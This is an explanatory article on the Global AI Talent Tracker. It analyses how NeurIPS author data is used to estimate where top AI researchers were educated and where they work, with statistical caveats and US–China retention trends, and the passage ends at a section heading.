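# The MacroPolo Global AI Talent Tracker: where leading AI researchers come from and where they work

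## What is the Global AI Talent Tracker, and how does it count researchers?

The Global AI Talent Tracker is a series of studies that estimate where leading AI researchers earned their first degrees and where they work now. The estimates are based on the author list of one large, selective yearly AI research conference, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, published the first edition in June 2020 and announced the second in March 2024. MacroPolo belonged to the Paulson Institute (2020), which former US Treasury secretary Henry Paulson founded in 2011 to work on relations between the United States and China. After MacroPolo closed, Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a third edition in September 2026.

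In *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, a 2024 episode of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast, Damien Ma, then MacroPolo's managing director, explained why the tracker draws its researchers from a conference. An AI industry needs computing power, data and highly trained people, and his team thought nobody had really looked at the people. AI researchers publish much of their work openly, and papers list their authors' names and employers, so anyone with enough time can look up the authors' careers. Reviewers have also rejected most of the conference's submissions. The list leaves out people who do not publish, which matters for judging a country's strength, and Ma did not present it as comprehensive.

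### The editions

The project grew out of three articles from 2019. In April, MacroPolo (2019) published Joy Dantong Ma's study of the 113 authors whose papers NeurIPS had picked for oral presentation in 2018. Of these authors, 60% worked for US employers and 29% had earned their first degree in the United States. Because of that gap, every later edition records both facts about each person.

In May, Matt Sheehan expanded the count to all 3,824 authors with papers at the same conference. His article, MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), used a rough method. He took the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, researched a random sample of 69 and scaled up the results. Some results came from very few people. He estimated that 78% of Chinese-born researchers with an American graduate education had stayed with American institutions, based on 11 people out of 14, with a margin of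 error of 22 percentage points. MacroPolo's July article, *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, covered 15,616 authors from a decade of conferences, again by extrapolating from a sample. Its margins of error ranged from 10% to 23% of the estimated headcounts.

Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee wrote the 2020 edition, the first to carry the tracker's name. They researched 675 authors of every background from NeurIPS 2019. Version 2.0 repeated the study for NeurIPS 2022. MacroPolo labelled it the 2023 update, although the Paulson Institute's announcement, *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024), came out on March 6, 2024. The update's main authors included Ruihan Huang and AJ Cortese, who both discussed the results in MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024).

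MacroPolo later shut down, in 2025 according to the successor edition, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. MacroPolo's team wrote in a farewell notice that the Paulson Institute would concentrate its research on supporting its own programs, and that "no new work will be published" on the archived site. Binyi Yang and Damien Ma wrote the successor edition, which they call "AI Talent v3.0". The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) identifies Ma as Carnegie China's director.

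The new edition is far larger. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, and Damien Ma and Yang covered about 40% of them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), gives the exact number as 10,280, citing Damien Ma's article in the *Washington Post*. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. AI coding tools helped process the entries, and people checked the results.

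### From a paper to a country

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up on part of the original sample, gives the fullest account of the 2020 procedure. The 2020 team drew 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and took every author on them, which produced the 675 names. The team searched LinkedIn, personal websites and university pages for each person's undergraduate university, graduate university and current institution, and recorded the country of each. It also recorded where the current institution was headquartered. Some researchers hold both a professorship and a company job. In the 2025 follow-up, Sheehan and Zhuang assigned each of them to the affiliation listed on their new research, and checked personal websites when someone published under both.

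The tracker defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. This is a stand-in for nationality, which researchers rarely state in public, and it misclassifies some people who study abroad. A student who grows up in Shanghai and goes to college in the United States counts as American, and a Korean who takes a bachelor's degree in Beijing counts as Chinese. In his 2019 article, Sheehan used the location of the high school where he could find it, and he warned that the substitute might slightly understate the number of Chinese authors. Later editions use only the undergraduate degree, so "Chinese-origin" in their results is best read as "educated in China to bachelor's level".

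Place of work is harder to determine, because MacroPolo used two rules, one based on where the employer is headquartered and the other on where the researcher is physically located. The headquarters rule assigns a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing, to the United States, while the physical location rule assigns the same person to China. Sheehan used the headquarters rule throughout his 2019 article and gave this laboratory as his example. The 2020 edition uses both rules. In MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), a chart that breaks down the staff of American institutions by origin uses headquarters, while the next chart, on where researchers from China now live, uses physical location.

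The same problem arises in Europe. According to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a companion to version 2.0, most top-tier researchers there outside universities work for American companies with large European offices, such as Google's DeepMind in London. The headquarters rule adds these researchers to the American total even though they work in Europe. Readers comparing two charts from the tracker therefore have to check that both use the same rule.

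MacroPolo ranked institutions by a "fractional count of authors". Fractional counting usually gives each paper one point, split equally among its authors. A paper with three authors at Tsinghua University and one at Google would then add 0.75 to Tsinghua's score and 0.25 to Google's, whereas a headcount would add three and one. This keeps one paper with thirty authors from raising an institution's score as much as thirty researchers on separate papers would. The institutional rankings and the country shares of researchers may therefore measure different things.

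### The "top 20%" and the "top 2%"

MacroPolo counts everyone with an accepted paper as a top-tier researcher and describes the group as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. It bases that figure on the conference's acceptance rate, which MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) puts at 21.6% for 2019 and 25.6% for 2022. But the acceptance rate is a share of papers, so it doesn't show what share of researchers the group represents.

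In 2019, 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers, according to a passage from the tracker quoted in the blog post *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021). The post puts the number of authors with accepted papers at about 5,000. On those figures, about 31% of the researchers had at least one paper accepted, while 21.6% of the papers were accepted. The share of researchers is higher because one person can be an author on several submissions and needs only one to be accepted.

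The 31% figure covers only people who submitted work to NeurIPS. It leaves out AI researchers who send their work to other conferences or work at companies that keep results private. Without knowing how many of them there are or how good they are, nobody can say what share of the whole field the NeurIPS authors represent. The group also includes graduate students, and a student who ran one experiment for a paper counts as much as the professor who conceived it.

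Reviewers' judgments are noisy as well. Writing on the NeurIPS blog with the conference's 2021 program chairs, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues cite experiments, including at that year's conference, in which separate panels of reviewers disagreed significantly about papers. With different panels, some authors on the list would have been replaced by others. The standard for acceptance may also have changed. The number of accepted papers rose about fourfold, from 1,428 in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025. If the number of equally strong researchers did not grow as fast, the 2025 authors are a less select group than the 2019 authors.

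MacroPolo calls the smaller group the most elite researchers, or the top 2%. It consists of authors whose papers NeurIPS selected for oral presentation, a definition Damien Ma gave on Odd Lots. Oral presentation is a distinction because most papers at the conference appear only as posters. The 2019 articles used the same test but called the group the top 1%.

The 2% Damien Ma mentions on the podcast, like the 20%, appears to be a share of submitted papers, although his wording could be taken to mean that 2% of accepted authors give talks. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2022) lists 184 oral papers in the main program, which is 1.9% of the 9,634 full submissions but 6% of the 2,905 accepted papers. The acceptance rates are also inconsistent. The sheet gives 20%, but its totals work out to 30%, and MacroPolo's rate for the same conference lies between the two. It is safer to read the tiers as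 "authors of accepted papers" and "authors of papers chosen for a talk", and to ignore the percentages.

### How precise are the shares?

Any share that comes from a sample carries a margin of error. In the 2020 edition, 29% of the researchers had taken their first degree in China. If the 675 people were a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 675) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points either way. The true share among all authors at NeurIPS 2019 would then probably lie between about 26% and 32%.

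The real margin is wider because the team sampled papers and then counted everyone on them. Co-authors often share a laboratory, and often a country of origin, so each extra author on a paper adds less information than an independently chosen researcher would. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ measures how alike group members are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. Here m is 675 ÷ 175, or about 3.9. With an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the margin grows from 3.4 to 4.7 points. If co-authors always came from the same country, the sample would give no more information than 175 independently chosen researchers, and the margin would be 6.7 points. China's rise from 29% to 47% between the first two editions is too large to be explained by errors of this size, but a shift of three or four points for a smaller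 country could easily be chance.

Estimates for subgroups are less precise. MacroPolo warned that its 2022 sample included fewer than 35 researchers in the Middle East category. In a sample of 35, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, even without adjusting for co-authorship.

Carnegie's sample of 10,280 is large enough to nearly eliminate this kind of error. The same formula gives a margin of about one point, and less after adjusting for the fact that the sample covers two fifths of all the authors. But a larger sample would not correct bias in who gets included. The study traced people with full career histories, from first degree to current employer, as Stan describes it, and about 15,400 authors were left out. If, for example, senior professors omit their bachelor's degrees from their OpenReview profiles more often than doctoral students do, the sample will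 lean young and overstate any country whose researchers are mostly young.

Carnegie found that 57% of 2025 authors had first degrees from China. A separate analysis by *The Economist*, which 凤凰网 also cites, found 51% for the same conference. The six-point gap is far too large to be sampling error at this sample size. The two results would agree if the share were 47% among the authors Carnegie left out, but different counting rules could also explain the gap.

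The 2020 edition probably had missing records too. Its published shares imply about 110 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions (56% of 29% of 675), but Sheehan and Zhuang found exactly 100 in the dataset. Unknown first degrees for about one author in eleven would explain the difference, and so might weighting. Still, the 2020 team looked up each person on a random list, while Carnegie relied on what researchers had entered about themselves. Damien Ma and Yang describe their method as the same as before apart from the AI tools and the larger sample. But the way people enter the sample also changed, which could account for part of any change in the results between 2022 and 2025.

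### The unsigned "Version 3.0"

In 2026, readers who search for the tracker may instead find an unsigned page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* on an .org domain named archivemacropolo. The domain once carried MacroPolo's old articles and farewell notice. The page is labeled "Version 3.0", which is easy to confuse with Carnegie's "v3.0". According to the page, 38% of 4,622 researchers earned their first degrees in China, and only 11% of the China-educated group still work there, down from 16% in 2019.

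Those numbers match neither of the documented series. The share with first degrees from China was already 47% in MacroPolo's 2022 data and is 57% in Carnegie's 2025 data. MacroPolo found that 34% stayed in China in 2019, about double the unsigned page's 16% for that year, and Carnegie found that 69% did in 2025.

The pages on the domain are also inconsistent with each other. On the home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, the share trained in China is 47% instead of 38%. That page describes the 4,622 researchers in one place as the NeurIPS 2024 authors and in another as all the authors from three conferences, which accepted 9,087 papers in total according to the page's list. The number is implausibly low as a full count of either group, since NeurIPS 2025 alone had more than 25,000 authors. Another page, *Methodology*, lists NeurIPS as the only source and gives no sample size.

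The home page describes the site as an "independent research platform" that continues to produce analysis, but it names no one. Another page, *China AI talent analysis*, credits MacroPolo and the Paulson Institute as its original publishers, but it contains policy advice that isn't in the 2019 article on that subject. Figures from "Version 3.0" should not be compared with those from the three signed editions.

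## Where do top AI researchers take their first degrees, and where do they work?

Across the three signed editions, China's share of top-tier researchers rose by both origin and place of work, while the American share fell on both measures. China was already the most common country of origin in 2019. The United States was still the most common place of work in 2022, but China had passed it by 2025.

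| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022, first published | 2022, restated in 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 20% | 13% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |

The 2019 figures are the ones Sheehan and Zhuang give for the 2020 edition. Many readers saw the first set of 2022 figures in WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a syndicated New York Times story from March 2024. For 2025, Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean news report, gives the headcounts behind Carnegie's percentages. Of the 10,280 researchers, 4,174 worked in China and 3,514 in the United States.

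### Two sets of figures for 2022

Carnegie's 2022 figures differ from the ones MacroPolo published for the same conference. The share working in the United States differs most, at 42% in MacroPolo's version and 46.4% in Carnegie's, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The other three shares differ by one or two points. Carnegie's key takeaways and the press reports on them use the new figures without explaining the revision, so the reason is unclear.

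MacroPolo may have counted researchers by physical location and Carnegie by their employer's headquarters, which would fit the higher US share and the lower Chinese one. But that wouldn't explain why the American share of first degrees also rose, from 18% to 19.8%, which is more than rounding can account for. Carnegie must have changed something else too. It may have recoded some researchers, or dropped those with incomplete career histories, as it did for 2025.

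How fast the United States seems to be losing ground depends on which figures are used. The first three published figures for the American share (59%, 42% and 34%) give a fall of 17 points from 2019 to 2022 and only 8 from 2022 to 2025. On Carnegie's figures, the second fall was 12 points. MacroPolo's figures are safer for the first period and Carnegie's for the second. With those sources, the US share of researchers fell by more than ten points in each period, and China's rose by more than ten.

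### Why China's shares rose

MacroPolo's staff attributed much of the growth in Chinese-educated researchers to new university programs. Damien Ma told the New York Times that China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs since 2018, and his colleague Ruihan Huang gave MIT Technology Review a similar explanation.

These programs can explain little of the rise from 29% to 47%, because a student who entered one in 2018 would normally have graduated in 2022, and few people publish at NeurIPS before they finish their first degree. They may have contributed to the further rise by 2025. Damien Ma also said that many of the programs taught industrial and manufacturing applications rather than the generative AI that American companies were working on. A more likely cause of the early rise is that students already in computer science and related subjects moved into AI.

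The share of top-tier researchers working in China grew because more researchers were educated there and a larger proportion of them stayed. In Carnegie's data, 57% of Chinese-educated researchers worked in China in 2022 and 69% in 2025. If the figure had remained at 57%, China would have had about a third of all top-tier researchers in 2025 instead of 41%, so each cause accounts for about half of China's gain since 2022.

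Researchers overall also became less likely to work abroad. MacroPolo found that 42% of top-tier researchers in 2022 worked outside the country of their first degree, 13 points fewer than in 2019. (That implies 55% for 2019, while MacroPolo's 2020 analysis gives 53%.) The growing number of Chinese-educated researchers would have raised this figure by itself, since about two thirds of them worked abroad in 2019. With the 2022 mix of researchers and the 2019 rates of working abroad, the figure would have been about 56%. The fall to 42% therefore reflects a change in where people chose, or were able, to work.

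Carnegie's counts suggest that the share working abroad in 2025 was no higher than about 40%. Chinese, American, European and South Korean researchers who worked in their home country or region alone made up about 60% of its sample. This calculation treats Europe as a single country, so an Italian working in Germany counts as having stayed.

### Who works at American institutions

In 2019, 31% of the top-tier researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. By 2022, the share with first degrees from China had grown to 38% and the share with first degrees from the United States to 37%. The two countries' combined share rose from 58% to 75%.

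Carnegie reports that the Chinese-educated share of researchers working in the United States rose by another 4 points between 2022 and 2025, but those points can't be added to MacroPolo's 38% because Carnegie started from a lower figure. According to Herald Economy, 21.2% of the 5,903 Chinese-educated researchers in Carnegie's sample worked in the United States. That is about 1,250 people, or 36% of the 3,514 researchers there, so Carnegie's 2022 share must have been about 32%, six points below MacroPolo's figure for the same conference. This disagreement is larger than any in the table, and there is no explanation for it in the findings or the coverage.

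By the same counts, American-educated researchers made up about 35% of the US total in 2025. The two groups were almost equal in size, as they had been in MacroPolo's 2022 data. In China, by contrast, about 97% of researchers were Chinese-educated. Only 118 of the 4,174 working there had taken their first degree in another country.

### The most elite researchers

The word "elite" causes confusion in reports on the tracker. MacroPolo reserved "most elite" for researchers with oral papers, while Carnegie calls everyone with an accepted paper elite. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review wrote that researchers from China made up over a quarter of the world's top AI experts, while the New York Times, describing the same study, wrote that China produced almost half of the top researchers. The lower figure covers researchers with oral papers, and the higher one covers everyone with an accepted paper.

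Among researchers who wrote oral papers, the share educated in China rose from about 10% in 2019 to 26% in 2022, when 28% were educated in the United States. If the 184 oral papers had four or five authors each, that two-point gap was fewer than 20 researchers.

Chinese-educated researchers still made up a much smaller share of this group than of all accepted authors, 47% of whom were Chinese-educated. American-educated researchers made up a larger share, 28% compared with 18%. An American-educated author was therefore almost three times as likely as a Chinese-educated one to have a paper chosen for a talk. The difference was larger in 2019, when Chinese-educated researchers made up 29% of all accepted authors but only about a tenth of the oral group.

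The United States also had a larger lead as a place of work for this group than for top-tier researchers as a whole. MacroPolo described it as "far and away the leading destination" in 2022. Carnegie's key takeaways for 2025 do not cover researchers with oral papers separately. China's lead as a place of work is among everyone with an accepted paper, and it may not hold for the smaller group.

### Leading institutions and other countries

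Google had more top-tier researchers than any other institution in 2022, and Peking University had the most in 2025. In 2022, Carnegie's top ten included eight American institutions, Microsoft and Meta among them, and two Chinese ones, Tsinghua and Peking. By 2025 it had five Chinese universities, four American institutions and South Korea's KAIST, a science and technology university that had climbed from fifteenth to third. Google had fallen to seventh and was the only company left in the top ten.

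These rankings are based on where authors work, and they favor large universities whose graduate students publish. A company can fall in the rankings because it publishes less of its research, even if it employs as many good researchers as before. Chinese institutions were already rising in MacroPolo's 2022 ranking. Three more Chinese universities and the technology company Huawei had joined the leading group since 2019, although 60% of that group was still American.

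South Korea also supplied a larger share of the researchers, 5.7% in 2025 compared with 4.8% in 2022, and most of them worked in South Korea. In Singapore, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. This reversed an earlier decline. MacroPolo had reported that Singapore lost 65% of its top-tier researchers between 2019 and 2022, but that figure came from a small sample, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

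India's share of first degrees fell from 8% in 2019, as reported by China Banking News, to 6.2% in 2022 and 4% in 2025. Nearly all Indian researchers worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth worked in India in 2022. No Indian institution appeared in Carnegie's ranking in either year.

Europe's share of first degrees slipped from 7.2% in 2022 to 6.4% in 2025, and ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking. But Carnegie found Europe slightly more attractive as a place to work than in 2022. In 2025, 6.9% of researchers worked there, and another 3% worked in the United Kingdom, which Carnegie lists separately. Europe supplied 17% or 18% of researchers in 2019, depending on the account. The drop to about 7% by 2022 is steep enough that the editions may have grouped countries differently.

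### Falling shares and rising totals

A country's share of researchers can fall while its number of researchers grows, because the conference has grown so much. Multiplying each year's accepted papers by a country's share of researchers gives a rough number of "paper-equivalents". For the United States in 2019, 59% of 1,428 papers is about 840.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
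| US paper-equivalents | 840 | 1,120 | 1,980 |
| Chinese paper-equivalents | 160 | 750 | 2,390 |

By this measure, American output at the conference more than doubled in six years, even though the US share of researchers fell from 59% to 34%. Chinese output grew about fifteenfold from a very low base. The American share fell because research elsewhere, mostly in China, grew faster, so the decline does not by itself mean that researchers left the United States. Using Carnegie's restated share for 2022 would raise that year's American figure from about 1,120 to about 1,230, which does not change the pattern.

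The calculation is approximate because the shares are of authors, not papers. If Chinese papers have more authors on average than American ones, the table overstates the number of papers China produced.

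## How many Chinese-educated researchers stay in the United States?

About one in five researchers with a Chinese first degree who had a paper at NeurIPS 2025 worked in the United States, down from more than half in 2019. But 87% of the Chinese-educated authors who were at American institutions in 2019 were still working at one in 2025. The first two figures cover all Chinese-educated authors at each year's conference, while the 87% covers only those who were already in the United States in 2019.

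| People counted | Share in the United States |
|---|---|
| Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2019 | 56% |
| Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2022 | about a third |
| Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 21% |
| Chinese-educated authors with a US graduate degree, 2019 | 88% |
| Authors of any origin with a US graduate degree, 2022 | 80% |
| Chinese-educated authors at US institutions in 2019, traced to 2025 | 87% |

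The 56% comes from the 2020 edition, which placed another 34% of Chinese-educated authors in China by physical location, or 37% by institution. The 2022 figure for the United States can be calculated from other published shares. MacroPolo found that 42% of all authors worked in the United States and that 38% of those were Chinese-educated, so Chinese-educated authors working there made up 16% of all authors. Since 47% of all authors were Chinese-educated, about a third of the Chinese-educated authors worked in the United States. Carnegie's restated figures give nearly the same result.

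The 88% figure covers only people who had finished graduate school in the United States. Another 10% of that group had gone back to China. The figure leaves out everyone who never studied in the United States, including researchers who arrived later in their careers. He Kaiming, for example, earned his doctorate in Hong Kong, worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and is now a tenured professor at MIT, according to 凤凰网.

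For 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that 80% of researchers who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and that 90% of those who did so in China stayed in China. The 80% includes people from countries whose graduates leave more often, so it doesn't show that the share of Chinese researchers staying in the United States fell by eight points.

MacroPolo's 88% stay rate combines new graduates with people who settled in the United States decades ago, so even a sharp change among new graduates would barely affect it at first. In 2019, when the US government had just begun restricting visas for Chinese graduate students, MacroPolo warned that such data might be "a lagging indicator".

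### What happened to 100 researchers

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-educated authors from the 2020 edition who were at US institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral positions. Many had moved from universities into industry since 2019, and more than half of those at companies worked for one of seven large firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three had founded American startups.

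Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and started Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and American startups build products on its openly available Kimi models. Counting Yang as one departure out of a hundred reveals little about how much his departure mattered.

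With a sample of 100, the 95% range is about 79% to 92% for the share who stayed and 5% to 17% for the share who went to China. Both ranges should be somewhat wider because the sample includes co-authors, who may make similar choices. The follow-up also counts researchers by their institution's home country, so someone who moved from Seattle to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would still be among the 87 counted as staying. Press reports usually describe all 87 as living in the United States.

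Thirteen of the 100 researchers left in six years, a little over 2% a year, which is not unusual. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), on the fears of Chinese-American scientists, reports that about 87% of Chinese people with science and engineering doctorates stay. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used later publications to trace people who earned American doctorates between 1980 and 2019. About 10% had left within five years and 25% within fifteen. For work related to AI, the fifteen-year figure was between 20% and 30%. If the 100 researchers kept leaving at the same rate, 29% would leave in fifteen years. More than half of the graduates in the 2025 study were American, and Americans seldom emigrate, so its foreign graduates must have left at higher rates than these averages.

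Six years may be too short to show how many will stay. China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View*, an analysis of career histories on OpenReview, estimates that researchers who return to China typically do so seven to ten years after their doctorate. If that is right, people who were students in 2019 have not yet reached the point at which many return. But the estimate comes from comparing older graduates with younger ones, and the older group has had more time to return but also faced a different job market.

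Data on professors are even harder to interpret. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had joined American universities after 2018, which the study takes as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. But the same data show the number of these professors growing by about 10% a year, and at that rate 49% would be in their first seven years even if nobody had left. Their starting dates therefore can't show how many professors left.

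### Why China's retention rate rose

While most of the researchers already in the United States stayed there, China kept a growing share of the people it educated. Its retention rate was about a third in 2019 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, rose to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers with almost 4,000 authors and found that 68% of the Chinese-educated authors worked in China in 2025. This supports Carnegie's figure, which relies on profiles that researchers fill in themselves.

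Retention can rise because fewer people go abroad to study or because more of them come back. The Economist's figures make it possible to estimate how much each contributed. About three fifths of the Chinese-educated authors in 2025 had continued their studies in China. Of those with a graduate degree from abroad, 28% had returned, compared with 12% in 2019. If 95% of the home-trained group stayed, a little more than the 90% reported for 2022, the retention rate in 2025 would be

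0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.28 ≈ 0.68,

which matches the rate The Economist found. Under the same assumption, a retention rate of 34% in 2019 would mean that only about 27% had continued their studies in China. (Sheehan's small sample from 2018 put the share at 35%.) On these numbers, between two thirds and four fifths of the rise comes from people studying at home, and the rest comes from higher return rates.

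The 28% is far above the 10% of Sheehan and Zhuang's group who went to China, but it covers a broader group that includes graduates of British or Singaporean universities, people who had returned before 2019, and researchers who finished their degrees after 2019. Newer graduates may well be leaving the United States more often than the 2019 group did. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia, in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, that about 30% of the AI researchers around the student return to China. That is one person's impression, and testing it would require a follow-up of recent graduates.

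The roughly even split between the two causes of China's gain since 2022, more graduates and higher retention, comes from a short calculation. China's home-educated workforce, as a share of all authors, is its share of first degrees multiplied by its retention rate:

| | First degree in China | Retention rate | Educated and working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 26% |
| 2025, if retention had not changed | 57% | 57% | 32% |
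| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39% |

Educating more researchers adds about six points and keeping more of them adds about seven, if education is counted first. If retention is counted first, it adds between five and six points, and educating more researchers adds between seven and eight.

Chinese-educated researchers in the United States made up about 16% of all authors in 2019 and 12% in 2025. Their contribution still rose, from the equivalent of roughly 230 papers to 710, because the conference grew. Even if everyone from 2019 had stayed and kept publishing, most of the 2025 group would have arrived or begun publishing since then. Chinese-educated researchers are still coming to the United States in large numbers, but those in the country are a much smaller share of the researchers China educates than before.

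### DeepSeek's authors

Research on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provides a check that doesn't depend on NeurIPS. In a June 2026 update to an earlier study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 356 people named on the company's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The share for all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on the careers of the other 85.

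This supports the finding that many Chinese researchers now reach the top of the field without leaving China. The study is much weaker evidence about how many leave the United States. Of the authors who had worked or studied abroad, 70.3% ended up in China, and Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave". But the sample includes only people who wrote papers for a company in China, so Chinese researchers who went to the United States and joined Google or Stanford could hardly appear in it. The 70.3% is therefore not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general.

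In the first version of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston found that 24% of the authors had ties to the United States, and that 63% of that group had spent only one year there. These short stays may reconcile their findings with The Economist's report that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree, because a visiting student can have an American affiliation on a paper without earning an American degree.

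### What "30 to 1" means

Carnegie also reports that Chinese-educated researchers working in the United States outnumber American-educated researchers working in China by 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. This ratio can easily be misread as a count of people moving in each direction during one year. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for instance, describes the smaller group as having "made the opposite journey". A Chinese researcher who returns from California to Beijing reduces the larger group by one but does not join the smaller group.

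About 1,250 Chinese-educated researchers in Carnegie's sample worked in the United States, so the ratio implies that about 42 American-educated researchers worked in China. The imbalance is partly because China educated more than four times as many of the researchers as the United States did. The share of Chinese-educated researchers who worked in the United States was 21%, about seven times the share of American-educated researchers who worked in China (about 3%).

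The ratio's fall from 46 to 30 may be due to chance. A ratio of 46 to 1 implies only about three American-educated researchers in China for every thousand authors in the 2022 sample. One more would have lowered the ratio to the mid-thirties.

Carnegie's figures, a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China, are also totals over whole careers. Each is the number of people in the sample who work in the country minus the number educated there, which for China is 4,174 minus 5,903.

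Measured as a share of all authors, China's net loss has hardly changed, at 18% in 2019, 19% in 2022 and 17% in 2025. China kept more of its graduates, but it also educated a much larger share of the field. The American net gain fell from 39% to 21% over the same period. Smaller net losses in the rest of the world match nearly all of that decline, partly because other countries supplied a smaller share of the authors.

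### Visa rules or Chinese jobs?

Carnegie gives two likely reasons why more researchers stay in China: its AI industry offers more jobs, and American visa rules make it harder to leave. Damien Ma told The News International that pay at Chinese AI companies was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. A presidential order of May 2020 suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers, and the US government has applied it to people from universities connected to China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military institutions.

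American barriers kept out some people who had already chosen the United States. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. Others had reason to hesitate. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. Chinese enrollment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019 and then fell by nearly 30%, according to *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins*, but that decline covers all subjects and includes the pandemic years.

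Job opportunities seem to matter more to the people who return. Early-career researchers who had moved back told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, told Nikkei Asia that working at the frontier of AI was possible in China too. Political distrust had also made the student less certain about American employers, so the two causes can both affect one person's decision.

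About 10% of Chinese-educated researchers worked outside both China and the United States in 2019, 2022 and 2025, so almost the entire fall in the American share matches a rise in the Chinese one. If American visa rules were the main reason for the change, more of these researchers should have gone to countries such as Britain, Canada or Singapore. This suggests that opportunities in China were important, although some students who couldn't get into an American program may have preferred a good Chinese university to a third country.

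Neither explanation fits the timing well. About two thirds of the rise in retention since 2019 had happened by the 2022 conference. Many of that year's authors would have chosen a graduate school before the May 2020 order, and ChatGPT, which set off the current hiring boom, wasn't released until the conference was under way. The pandemic's travel restrictions probably contributed. Retention was also rising elsewhere. The share of Indian-educated researchers working in India went from almost nothing to a fifth over the same three years, which the order on Chinese students can't explain.

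Some of the rise may come from researchers who had always worked in China sending more papers to NeurIPS, which would increase the retention rate even if migration stayed the same. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. No edition of the tracker separates the effect of increased submissions from changes in migration.

The visa order applies mainly to graduates of particular universities, so comparing them with graduates of unaffected universities is one way to measure its effect. If the order kept many people out, retention should have risen faster in the first group. The tracker's records of first degrees could support this comparison.

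Newer policies could affect people who have already settled. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. In September 2026, China introduced exit restrictions for people who violate its export controls. Both came too late to affect the NeurIPS 2025 figures.

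## Do the numbers show American or Chinese strength?

By the latest count, China educates and employs more top-tier researchers than the United States, but the United States attracts far more from abroad. Commentators have cited the tracker as evidence of American strength, of Chinese strength, and of American dependence on people educated in China. They mostly accept the same figures but disagree about which ones matter.

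### American strength through attraction

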